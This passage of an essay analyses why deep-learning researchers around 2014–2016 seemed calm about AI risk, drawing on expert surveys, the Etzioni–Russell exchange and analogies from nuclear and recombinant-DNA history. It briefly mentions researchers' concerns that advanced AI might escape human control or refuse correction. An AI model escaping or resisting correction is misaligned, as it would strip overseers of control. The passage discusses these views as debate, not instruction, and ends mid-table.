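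Some respondents were asked what outsiders got wrong, and 74 described a misunderstanding. Of these, 13 said that people underestimate how far off general AI is at the current rate of progress, and 11 mentioned the belief that AI will control us or fight us. Others mentioned fiction, or the idea that AI will be human-like or sentient. Ng and LeCun had been making the same complaints in interviews, so many of their colleagues agreed with them at least about the quality of the public debate.

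Alexander tried to combine the answers on Slate Star Codex in June 2017. Half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything within ten years. He estimated that about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's argument. Multiplying the three gives 14% who believed that AI might arrive soon, become vastly superior and have hostile goals, yet only 5% ranked the problem among the field's most important. He wondered whether the rest accepted every step but declined to worry because worrying would look weird. The multiplication works only if the three beliefs are independent, which he admitted he could not check. The first figure is also weak, since a person who gives something a 10% chance does not expect it.

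Only 21% of the researchers contacted responded. If all the others rejected Russell's argument, the share who accepted it would fall from 70% to about 15%. That is very unlikely, but nonrespondents did differ somewhat from respondents. They averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, although by their own tests chance would rarely produce them. The survey therefore somewhat underrepresents senior, heavily cited researchers, the kind journalists telephoned.

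By May 2016 respondents had lived through two years of headlines about Hawking and Musk, and some had signed the open letter, so their answers can't show what they would have said in early 2014, before the alarm.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016, Etzioni blamed much of the alarm on Bostrom in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review). He based his case on his own poll. In March, the main professional body of AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had sent the poll to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. Fellows are elected for contributions that usually span ten years or more. Eighty (41%) answered.

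The poll had a single question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked people for a date, not whether they saw a threat. He had called anything beyond 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that those who gave such a date saw no danger. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom had written that the dates in his own surveys were probably too early.

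They also argued that the two surveys agreed, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, repeated the point. The dates support them, because 25 years from 2016 is 2041, and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given even odds of human-level AI by 2050, with superintelligence some time later. Most of them would therefore have chosen "more than 25 years" as well.

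Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. Etzioni's numbers support his headline only if a danger more than 25 years away is no danger, and Ng made the same assumption in his remark about Mars. But Dafoe and Russell overreached when they said the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable". The survey had no "I don't know" option, and someone who chose "more than 25 years" may have thought superintelligence merely possible. The two also said little about the 20 fellows who chose "never", who are the best evidence in any of these surveys that a sizeable minority of senior researchers rejected the premise of the warnings.

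Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his poll as unique data on a question that scientists should settle with data. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences, but did not say why he had left out the threat.

All these figures show what some researchers thought between 2012 and 2016, not what researchers think in 2026. Later surveys included similar questions.

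### Whom the journalists asked

The Popular Science journalist had first contacted the researchers for a story in the print magazine, and he published their replies "with little to no editing or cherry-picking". He chose them by their research record, which is a reasonable way to avoid choosing by opinion, but he quoted only four people, two of them founders of the same company. All four (George, Phoenix, LeCun and Bengio) were early signatories of the open letter, which had come out less than three weeks before. His commentary never mentions the letter, and a reader would not have guessed that these calm experts had just called for research on making sure AI follows instructions.

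On Slate Star Codex, Alexander called the sceptics in such articles "cherry-picked". Strictly, that means reporters chose them for the answer they would give, and there is no evidence that the Popular Science writer did so. But it is fair to say that reporters kept returning to the same few people. Ng and LeCun ran famous laboratories, spoke well and answered their email. Quotes from Ng in three articles are still evidence of only one researcher's view.

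The sceptics' opinions were also not independent of one another. LeCun cited Bengio's writing to support his claim that there was plenty of time. Bengio and Ng both argued from the networks' need for labelled examples, so if that misled one of them about the future, it probably misled the other. If three people's opinions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as informative as the average of 1.5 independent opinions. The 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation here. The worried researchers' opinions were not independent either, since Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber came from one research circle.

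Russell's report that senior colleagues were "privately thinking" the issue very serious suggests that public calm may have hidden private worry. The anonymous surveys partly support him, because many more people acknowledged the problem in them than had ever done so to a newspaper. But few respondents put the problem ahead of others, so the surveys do not support "very seriously". Russell was also urging colleagues to take up the subject, and people tend to be agreeable to someone promoting a cause.

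Researchers' impressions of what their colleagues think generally deserve caution. AI Impacts found that more than half the respondents in 2016 believed they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything, but their forecasts varied very widely. Researchers who assumed most colleagues shared their view could have told a journalist in good faith that nobody serious was worried, or that everybody secretly was.

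### Whether the closest were the least alarmed

The differences in alarm among the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed could come from the groups' research aims rather than their knowledge of AI. The mean probability of existential catastrophe was 18% among the philosophers and theorists and 24% among the general-AI conference-goers, but 6% among the Greek researchers and 8% among the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, yet by their own account the vast majority of the conference-goers did technical work. The conference-goers differed in having made general AI their aim, and people who spend a career on something are more likely to think it possible and to think about what it would do. That would produce the gap between them and the less worried researchers even if both understood the machines equally well.

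None of the surveys measured closeness to deep learning. The 100 most-cited authors were ranked by citations from all years, and most were older researchers who had worked in other branches of AI. The AAAI fellows were similarly senior. Grace and colleagues did survey the conferences where deep learning was flourishing, but they did not separate people who trained deep networks from the statisticians and theorists who published beside them. They found that citations and seniority did not predict when a respondent expected machines to outperform people, but this does not show whether closeness to deep learning predicted worry about its dangers.

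Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire comes closest to measuring this, with an item that asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose as many as they liked, and 40% chose artificial neural networks, compared with 48% for cognitive science. Those who favoured a particular approach did not differ noticeably from the others in the dates they gave. But respondents who chose neural networks had not necessarily worked with them, and the comparison was again about dates rather than worry.

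The evidence supports only a narrow form of the claim. The deep-learning researchers whom reporters found were calmer than Hawking and Musk, and most machine-learning researchers who answered surveys in 2016 saw no urgency, though most of them also thought the warnings had some merit. Whether alarm fell steadily as people got closer to the results is unknown, and the views of people far from the research are as poorly measured as those of people close to it. These surveys did not cover what physicists or businessmen thought of the danger, and Hawking and Musk may have been no more typical of their professions than Ng was of his.

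## Why the researchers closest to the results may have been calm

Khatchadourian reports that Bill Gates, speaking in China about people who say AI is not a problem, asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

There are at least six possible explanations for the deep-learning researchers' calm, and how reassuring it is depends on which are true. An engineer's lack of worry about a bridge should comfort drivers if she has inspected it, but not if she has been busy with a different bridge. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were true, and whether the calm would then be evidence that the danger was small.

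| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Would the calm be evidence of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| They knew the systems' limits | Technical reasons, later dates than the worried gave, little surprise at new results | Yes, for the near future |
| They feared hype | The calmest had lived through AI winters and played down good news about AI too | Hardly |
| They had a commercial or professional interest | People in companies were calmer than people in universities | No |
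| They had other work to do | Many accepted the problem and worked on something else | No |
| Optimists choose the field | The keenest believers in AI worried least | No |
| Reporters asked about killer robots | The calm shrank when someone explained misaligned goals | Not about misaligned goals |

### Knowing what the systems could not do

Ng and Bengio gave technical reasons for their calm, and they described the networks of 2015 accurately. Other people who worked with such software had similar views. According to an NPR reporter, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. On Slate Star Codex, a reader who had taken Ng's machine-learning course wrote that most of the recent progress had come from simple statistical methods and a great deal of data, not "revolutionary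 cleverness". He had watched the same methods turn computer Go programs from weak amateurs into strong ones. He advised Alexander to build a model himself, as a good way to get his feet back on the ground. Knowing how much work it took to train a network for even one narrow task may have made the dangers seem remote.

The dates fit this explanation less well. If the calm researchers were calm because they knew the limits better, they should have expected human-level AI later than the worried people did. Alexander pointed out that Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom both expected it significantly later than the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He also looked through a collection of published forecasts and found that worried people didn't generally give earlier dates than sceptics. The latest date came from Stuart Armstrong, who had compiled the collection and worked on AI risk at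 Bostrom's institute. So knowledge of the limits can't explain why LeCun was calm and Bostrom wasn't, though it may well explain why LeCun was calmer than a newspaper reader who thought that a program able to caption a picture understood it.

The researchers also failed to foresee their own results. Russell told Khatchadourian, after talking to his contemporaries, that "Pretty much everyone sees examples of progress they just didn't expect." He gave the example of a video in which a four-legged robot regains its balance after one of its designers tries to kick it over. Tom Mitchell, who held a chair in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, said that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge, and that he no longer did, though he still knew of no good way to assemble the pieces. These researchers knew the limits of the 2015 networks very well, which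 gave them good reason to be calm about the next year or two. But they didn't know what the networks of 2018 would do, so those limits were a poor reason to be calm about 2040.

### AI winters and the fear of hype

In 2013, before any of the famous warnings, LeCun wrote on Google+ that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." Slate later used the line in an article against fearing AI, which Alexander quotes. Funding cuts during an AI winter also hit researchers who promised nothing, so careful scientists have a reason to object when others exaggerate.

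LeCun had lived through one such disappointment. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) calls his first success with neural networks, in 1995, "a false dawn", and Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* says that few people remember deep learning's "time in the intellectual wilderness" better than he does. In an exchange with IEEE Spectrum, reprinted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that his least favourite description of deep learning was that it "works just like the brain", because this gave it an aura of magic, which led to hype.

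Fear of hype is a poor explanation for the whole group's calm, though. Geoffrey Hinton had been through the same lean years as LeCun. Yet The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* describes a 2015 interview in which, in The Guardian's paraphrase, he thought Google was on the brink of algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation "and even flirtation". He was also the one who doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine. Ng was a schoolboy during the AI winter of the late 1980s, yet he was as dismissive as anyone.

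Fear of hype also affects what people say more than what they believe. If it kept researchers from voicing concern, they should have admitted more concern in anonymous surveys than in interviews, and they did. But the question in the 2016 survey was also better than most reporters' questions, so either the fear or the question could explain the gap. LeCun's dislike of exaggeration depended partly on his judgement of the systems' limits and was not simply a habit left over from the 1990s. He would not have called talk of clever machines hype if he had thought such machines were near.

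### Russell's obstacles

Stuart Russell explained his colleagues' lack of interest in February 2014, before Hawking's article and the replies to it, so he was not making excuses for an argument that had gone badly. GiveWell's notes of the conversation list four obstacles:

- **Perceived seriousness.** For years the idea of machines harming human society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that mostly lacked strong technical credentials.
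- **Defensiveness.** AI experts are deeply invested in the benefits of better AI, and some took claims of risk as an attack on the field by people who dislike technology.
- **Opportunity costs.** Most experts work on problems that matter in the near future, and abstract long-term risks would take time from those projects.
- **Lack of cohesion.** The field is large and fragmented, and no international organisation sets guidelines for designing highly intelligent systems.

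The fourth obstacle explains why nobody in particular had the job of thinking about the risk, but not why anyone was calm. The other three need separate tests.

Bostrom agreed with Russell about seriousness. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," he told Khatchadourian, and he thought academics stayed away for fear of being taken for one. The roboticist Andrew Davison began his web page on the subject "At the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". People with this fear would probably keep quiet until respectable colleagues spoke, and then speak too. Something like that happened at Puerto Rico in January 2015, when AI researchers met people from AI safety groups. Max Tegmark, the host, recalled being advised to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights. But people listened, and questions that had seemed fanciful to researchers seven years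 earlier began to look worth reconsidering. When Musk offered his $10 million, academics applied for it.

But fear of looking foolish explains silence better than it explains dismissal. Ng and LeCun discussed AI risk repeatedly and at some length, and Ng joked about it.

Defensiveness is easier to see in what people said. Oren Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", a diagnosis of the people who hold it. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer on technology, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion". But a field that wants to protect its reputation could just as well welcome safety research, as Russell argued. He thought that the benefits of advanced AI were enormous, that reckless use would destroy all of them, and that society would tolerate the technology, like nuclear power, only if it looked safe.

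Commercial interest doesn't explain who was calm either. LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Baidu were dismissive, but Shane Legg and Hinton worked for Google, and their doubts about control were among the strongest of any neural-network researcher's. Among academics, Bengio, Littman and Feigenbaum sounded calm, but Russell and McAllester didn't. Ng also kept warning audiences about lost jobs, and someone protecting his employer's interests would have been more careful about that than about machines hundreds of years away. A career in AI may have made it hard for anyone to think badly of the field, but that applies to Russell and Legg too, so it can't explain why they differed from LeCun.

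Opportunity cost explains the calm much better. It predicts that many researchers would accept that the problem exists but work on something else. The 2016 survey found such a group, since most respondents accepted Russell's argument and most thought other work in the field was more valuable. Ng's remark that safety research was not his cup of tea also fits this explanation, as does Bengio's memory of being glad that others were doing it.

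The researchers' calm is very weak evidence about the size of the risk, as a doctoral student's choice of project shows. She could spend four years lowering the error rate of a speech recogniser, which she can measure every evening and publish every spring. She could instead work on an off switch for a machine that nobody has built, though Russell said the field had no obvious framework for studying the question. The speech recogniser is better for her career whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in five.

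### Optimists in the field

Researchers may have been calm because people who worried about AI never went into the field. The best available test of this is the general-AI conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who had committed more to the success of AI than anyone else. They were the most worried of the four groups, though they should have been the calmest if enthusiasm for AI brought calm. Believing that AI will work seems to make people more worried about it.

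This test doesn't rule out a different version of the idea. A student who thought in 2005 that AI would end badly may have decided to study something else, and no survey of AI researchers would have included her. Legg, by contrast, entered the field because of his forecast. Nobody has counted how many people did either, so self-selection remains a reasonable guess with little evidence for or against it.

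### The question that the researchers heard

Reporters had mostly asked the researchers about killer robots and sentience. This explains their calm only to the extent that they would have expressed more concern about misaligned goals.

In its August 2015 review, GiveWell described "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. Its staff wrote to senior computer scientists, went to the Puerto Rico conference and read a discussion of Bostrom's book on the website Edge. They found the objections largely unconvincing, and they agreed with Russell that many critics had argued against the idea of a conscious machine driven by negative emotions, not a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. Busy people seldom write careful rebuttals of ideas they consider remote, so the lack of good counter-arguments may only show that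 the sceptics had given the matter little time. But sceptics who had not examined the arguments could not vouch that they were wrong.

The 2016 survey's result on Russell's argument fits the idea that talk of killer robots had made researchers calm. But Ng and LeCun may not have been among the respondents, and some well-known sceptics had heard the better argument and were unmoved. Etzioni had once given "a little counterpoint" to a talk by Bostrom, and LeCun later said he understood the argument about instrumental goals perfectly well. Their disagreement with the warnings was about dates and engineering, and misunderstanding explains little of it.

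### Builders who gave the warning

In other fields the people closest to a technology have sometimes raised the alarm themselves. In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the American bomb project, sent the government what is now called the Franck Report. Led by the physicist James Franck, they argued that other countries would soon have bombs too and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from other nations. Five days later four physicists at least as close to the work, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

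The two groups agreed about the physics and disagreed about politics, on which none of them had special knowledge. One difference between them fits Russell's point about opportunity cost. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the project by that summer and had time to think about consequences, while Los Alamos, which Oppenheimer directed, was still assembling the bomb. The project was also secret, so only insiders could have given the warning. In 2014 anyone could read the paper on the Atari system, and Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for years, so an AI researcher with private doubts could leave the warning to others.

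An earlier scare on the bomb project was closer to the fear of losing control. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might set off a reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the burning gas would lose energy too fast for the reaction to spread. His colleagues could check his reasoning, and some years later Teller helped write a fuller calculation that reached the same result. LeCun and Ng had no such calculation. They were calm because they judged that the machines were far off, which nobody could check except by waiting.

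In the case of recombinant DNA, builders stopped their own experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on cancer viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science that asked researchers everywhere to hold off two kinds of work:

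- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose laboratories had made the technique work the year before, were among those who signed the letter. The signatories acknowledged that the risk was potential and that hardly any data existed.

In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments that looked riskier. Nobody has since traced an outbreak of disease to such experiments, governments relaxed their rules, and some of the scientists involved came to think they had overreacted. So researchers who raise an alarm about their own work can be mistaken too, though in this case the mistake,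 if it was one, only delayed their work somewhat.

AI researchers also held their sceptical 2009 meeting at Asilomar. Berg's group could picture a laboratory worker falling ill the following month, and they could name the experiments to put off. In 2015 nobody could name a deep-learning experiment whose postponement would have made people safer. This favours the explanation that deep-learning researchers were calm because their systems were too limited to look dangerous, whereas the molecular biologists were alarmed by their own experiments. But Berg became concerned only after a telephone call from someone in a neighbouring speciality, who knew more about cancer viruses than about joining DNA.

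### What scientists thought of nuclear waste

Surveys of experts on nuclear risk allow a more systematic test. In 1990 Hank Jenkins-Smith and his team at the University of New Mexico surveyed five groups in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large nuclear facilities. The scientists among them were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in physics, chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and engineering, and 1,011 of the 1,513 who received the mailed questionnaire answered it. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear-weapons laboratory, paid for the study. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes the design and results.

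Respondents rated the risk of each stage of handling nuclear waste on a five-point scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". They also answered three agree-or-disagree questions about radiation, including whether the body can repair radiation-damaged tissue, which it can.

| Group | Radiation questions right, out of 3 | Saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in transporting waste |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.87 | 65% |
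| Sierra Club members (environmentalists) | 1.35 | 71% |
| State legislators | 1.41 | 27% |
| Business association members | 1.46 | 37% |
| Scientists | 2.27 | 28% |

Differences in knowledge only partly match the differences in worry between the groups. The scientists knew the most and worried far less than the public, but the legislators were as calm as the scientists and knew much less. The environmentalists, legislators and business people knew about the same amount, yet the environmentalists were around twice as likely as the other two groups to see serious risk. Within every group, people who got more questions right tended to see less risk. Among the scientists, however, that score and three measures of how people handle information together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in perceived risk. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues call their results on knowledge suggestive, since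 three questions are a rough test.

Respondents also said how they would react if a neutral source told them that the risk was greater, or smaller, than they had thought. All five groups were more willing to raise their estimate than to lower it, though this tendency was weakest among the scientists. One scientist wrote in the margin of the form that overestimating a risk is less harmful than underestimating it. Etzioni, by contrast, wanted to see the evidence before he worried.

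In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) found that, among the 1,011 scientists, life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

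The difference between employers is the best evidence here for the professional-interest explanation. It doesn't show that the jobs changed people's minds, because physicists who already think nuclear waste is safe are also more likely to work for its producers. The difference between fields is harder to explain by interest alone. Physicists know how reactors and storage casks work, and biologists know what radiation does to the body, so each group knows a different part of the subject. In 2015 LeCun and Ng knew how networks learn, but Legg and Russell had spent longer on the separate question of whether a machine far more capable than people would accept correction.

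Two further findings limit what we can conclude from experts' calm. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports that women scientists in the same two states saw substantially more nuclear risk than men did, and that differences in scientific training did not explain this. It also found that the effects of sex and field were additive, so scientists with equal knowledge can differ about a risk for reasons outside their science. Sex differences can't explain the 2015 dispute, though, because nearly all the well-known people on both sides were men. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, points out that most radiation experts rate nuclear power as less risky than the public does but rate medical X-rays and radon gas as more risky, so expertise changed which dangers they worried about. Ng, similarly, was calmer than the public about killer robots and more alarmed about jobs.

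### Closeness and certainty

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people closest to it and those furthest from it, and lowest in between. People who produce the knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain because they know its weak points. People who distrust the institutions behind it are uncertain as well. The most certain are committed to the technology but rely on what others tell them about it. MacKenzie developed the idea by studying missile guidance, where the engineers who tested the instruments had more doubts about accuracy than the officials who relied on their figures.

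The curve predicts that LeCun, Ng and Bengio would have had doubts about deep learning, and they did. An engineer who doubts that a missile will hit its target, or that a cask will hold its nuclear waste, has a reason to worry. But the danger Bostrom described comes mainly from a machine that is very good at getting what it aims for, so seeing every day how badly their machines worked could have reassured the three researchers.

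Ng's place in the trough also depends on which knowledge counts. He produced knowledge about how networks learn, but he had not studied when human-level AI would arrive or whether people could control it. Since he was also committed to the field, that would put him near the bottom of the trough on those two questions. His confidence about Mars fits that position, but his "I don't know" about the date does not.

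Even the people who produce a piece of work can be poor judges of it. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found it hard to separate the models' producers from their users, and the modellers were sometimes less able than users to spot the models' shortcomings. Scientists' values also influence their views of risk, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise, according to *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*. In 2015, forecasting human-level AI was well beyond everyone's expertise.

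### How much the calm reveals about the danger

The evidence best supports the explanation that Ng, Bengio and others told reporters what they did because they knew the limits of their systems, and partly because of the questions reporters chose. It also suggests that many researchers accepted Russell's argument but carried on as before because working on the risk would have taken time from their other research. Fear of hype fits LeCun but not Hinton. Employers' interests influenced, or at least correlated with, scientists' views of nuclear waste, but they do not match which researchers were calm about AI.

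Of these reasons, only knowledge of the limits makes the researchers' calm evidence about the danger, and the others weaken that evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 researchers would sound calm whatever the facts, because they are busy, wary of hype or thinking of film robots, and that the other 60 go by the evidence. If dangerous machines were less than ten years away, 20 of the 60 would miss the signs and stay calm, making 60 calm researchers in all. If the machines were further off, 55 of the 60 would be calm, making 95 in all. Hearing one researcher sound calm should then multiply the odds that the machines are further off by 95/60, or about 1.6, which would move someone who began at 50% to 61%. If all 100 went by the evidence in the same proportions, the factor would be 55/20, or 2.75, and the same person would move to 73%.

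That factor applies to a question on which these researchers had real knowledge. For the question of whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves in 2050, the factor must be close to 1, because knowing the networks of 2015 did little to help answer it. Hinton and LeCun knew those networks about equally well and gave opposite answers.

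## Whether their calm shows that capability results did not trigger the alarm

The researchers' calm may be poor evidence about the danger and still be good evidence about what started the alarm. The historical argument has four steps:

1. If the results of 2012–2014 triggered the alarm, the people who knew those results best should have been the most alarmed.
2. Deep-learning researchers knew the results best.
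3. They were among the least alarmed.
4. So something else triggered the alarm.

If capability results did not trigger the alarm, the trigger was presumably the arguments of Good, Bostrom and others about machines that outthink people. Those arguments reached a large audience in 2014 through a book and some famous endorsers.

The conclusion follows if every step is true, but the first can easily be false. Suppose that shortly after an airliner takes off, a loud thump under the floor frightens a nervous passenger. The pilot, who knows that the wheels have just folded away, doesn't react. The pilot's calm is excellent evidence that the aeroplane is safe, but it is no evidence that something other than the thump frightened the passenger.

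### Surprise and knowledge

People change their minds when something unexpected happens, and people who know a field well expect more of what happens in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider and an outsider both put the chance of human-level AI within 30 years at 10%. Then a network learns to write captions for photographs. The insider had thought this 90% likely if human-level AI was that near, and 80% likely if it wasn't. In 1,000 futures that match her beliefs, human-level AI arrives within 30 years in 100, and captions appear in 90 of those. Captions also appear in 720 of the other 900. So once captions have appeared, human-level AI is near in 90 futures out of 810, or about 11%.

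The outsider thought captions were 50% likely if human-level AI was near and only 10% likely if it wasn't. For him, captions appear in 50 of the 100 futures where it is near and in 90 of the 900 where it isn't, so it is near in 50 of the 140 futures with captions, or 36%. Both saw the same captions and reasoned correctly from what they believed, but his estimate more than tripled while hers hardly moved.

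The outsider isn't necessarily closer to the truth. He may have chosen his 10% because he thought a program had to understand a picture to describe it. If somebody explained how a network learns to match pictures with words, he might raise the 10% to 40%, which would bring his estimate back down to 12%, but the captions would still have caused his alarm.

A surprising result need not make someone think human-level AI is near. If they thought the result was only 10% likely whether or not human-level AI was near, it will astonish them without changing their estimate of how likely that is. The captions came some twenty years sooner than Tomaso Poggio had forecast, yet he did not conclude that human-level AI was near, because he thought the program merely associated words with objects. He wasn't entirely sure of this interpretation, and told Khatchadourian that human intelligence might be the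 same thing, "in which case I am wrong".

Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, himself a machine-learning researcher, explained to Khatchadourian how a result can be evidence of how far away human-level AI is. The brain might use a million separate tricks, such as one for smells and one for faces, in which case human-level AI was far away. Or it might use a couple of dozen general mechanisms that work together. Computers had by then become fairly good at vision without anyone building a million tricks. That made Mitchell less sure that the field was missing large pieces, but he did not sound frightened.

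The people who built the systems were more surprised by them than the insider in the example. In Breakout, one of the Atari games, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of tiles. DeepMind's system learned to send the ball round behind the wall and knock out the tiles from there. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hassabis called this the first time that "our machine surprised us". An insider who thought such a result 60% likely if human-level AI was near, and 30% likely otherwise, would have raised her estimate of the chance that it was near from 10% to 18%. Greater familiarity can therefore explain why insiders changed their estimates less than outsiders did, but perhaps not why some insiders seem not to have changed theirs at all.

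Musk's case is close to a test of this, because he had seen some of the same work as DeepMind's founders. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that he posted a comment on the website Edge in November 2014 and that it soon disappeared. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong discussion, preserves the text. He wrote that progress was "incredibly fast" and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most.

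The founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), wrote *General Purpose Learning Machines* for the same website soon afterwards. They noted that some people had begun to predict that human-level AI was just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote. They thought it would take a generation of talented researchers with plenty of computing power. They knew their systems far better than an investor could, and they drew a much milder conclusion, as the calculation would lead us to expect.

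Musk's alarm is hard to compare with the founders' calm. Several people in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Musk's "something seriously dangerous" need not mean human-level AI, since a clever computer virus might qualify. One of them, who had a technical background in AI, thought that watching demonstrations and talking with chief executives did not make Musk an expert. The founders also had a company's reputation to protect, which gave them a reason to sound calmer than they were.

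### Who was closest to the results

Journalists treated closeness to the technology as a credential. The one who interviewed Ng for Fusion, in an article Splinter republished, contrasted him with people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", but a few paragraphs later mentioned Hassabis as a practitioner who was more worried. Both men were close to deep learning in different ways, so the view held by "the closest" depends on which kind of closeness one means.

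| Meaning of "closest" | People | Views in 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced one of the results of 2012 | Hinton, Sutskever, Ng (the network that recognised cats) | Hinton doubted control; Sutskever signed the open letter; Ng dismissed the danger |
| Invented a method behind the results | LeCun, Sutton | LeCun thought the danger far off; Sutton expected machines to escape control |
| Ran a large laboratory | Ng, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis | Hassabis wanted an ethics board; the others played the danger down |
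| Set out to build general AI | Legg, Hassabis, Schmidhuber | Legg and Hassabis concerned; Schmidhuber doubted control but was an optimist |
| Studied how very capable machines would behave | Legg, Russell, Omohundro | All concerned |

The claim that the people closest to the research were the least alarmed is most accurate for those who ran laboratories, but even among them Hassabis was an exception.

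Legg and Hassabis are the obvious counterexamples, but neither was an author on the December 2013 paper with the Atari result that made DeepMind famous. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Defazio and Graepel, 2014) lists its seven authors. Legg and Hassabis are the last two of nineteen authors on a later version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which came out after the alarm had begun. Still, they founded and ran the company, so they would have known about the Atari system before almost anybody outside the team of seven.

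Legg and Hassabis were concerned before the system existed, however. Legg's thesis dates from 2008, and Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that he and his co-founders had "felt this for a long time", meaning that people had to use AI responsibly. Their concern shows that some of the people closest to the system were worried, but it doesn't support the view that the results worried them. Evidence for that view would be someone who was calm in 2011, saw the results, and had become worried by 2014. Russell said that senior colleagues had privately begun to worry, and some of them may fit this description, but he did not name them.

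Hinton, Sutskever and LeCun were all close to the 2012 image-recognition result, but they can't be counted as three calm insiders. Hinton and Sutskever produced it with Krizhevsky. Hinton was calm about the date but gloomy about the outcome. Sutskever had signed the open letter, which reveals almost nothing about how worried he was. LeCun did not take part in the 2012 work, but it used his type of network, which had been used to read cheques since the 1990s. He therefore had less reason than most people to be startled by its success, which makes him the best real example of the insider who moves from 10% to 11%.

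DeepMind's founders, too, were both concerned and calm. Their essay said they had been telling people for years to think "very seriously" about the safety and ethics of AI. They then welcomed the difficulty of the remaining problems because it would give researchers time to work through those questions. TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quotes Hassabis as saying that any technology people need to worry about was "many, many decades away". Laughing, he had told another reporter that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but he added that "we are on the first rungs of the ladder", a remark that 9to5Google reprinted. A journalist could accurately have presented Hassabis as either worried or relaxed.

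Hawking and his co-authors cited, among other examples, the computer that won Jeopardy!, which IBM built without Ng or LeCun. If that computer was what alarmed Hawking, a capability result did trigger his alarm, and deep-learning researchers' calm about their own networks doesn't show otherwise.

### How far the calm should move a historian

Suppose a historian starts out thinking that ideas and results are equally likely to have triggered the alarm. She estimates an 80% chance that the leading deep-learning researchers would sound calm if ideas were the trigger, and a 50% chance if results were, since the same results might well have worried the researchers too. After hearing them sound calm, she should raise her probability that ideas were the trigger from 50% to 80/(80 + 50), or about 62%.

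The numbers are guesses, so it is worth changing them.

| Chance of calm researchers if ideas were the trigger | Chance if results were the trigger | Resulting chance that ideas were the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
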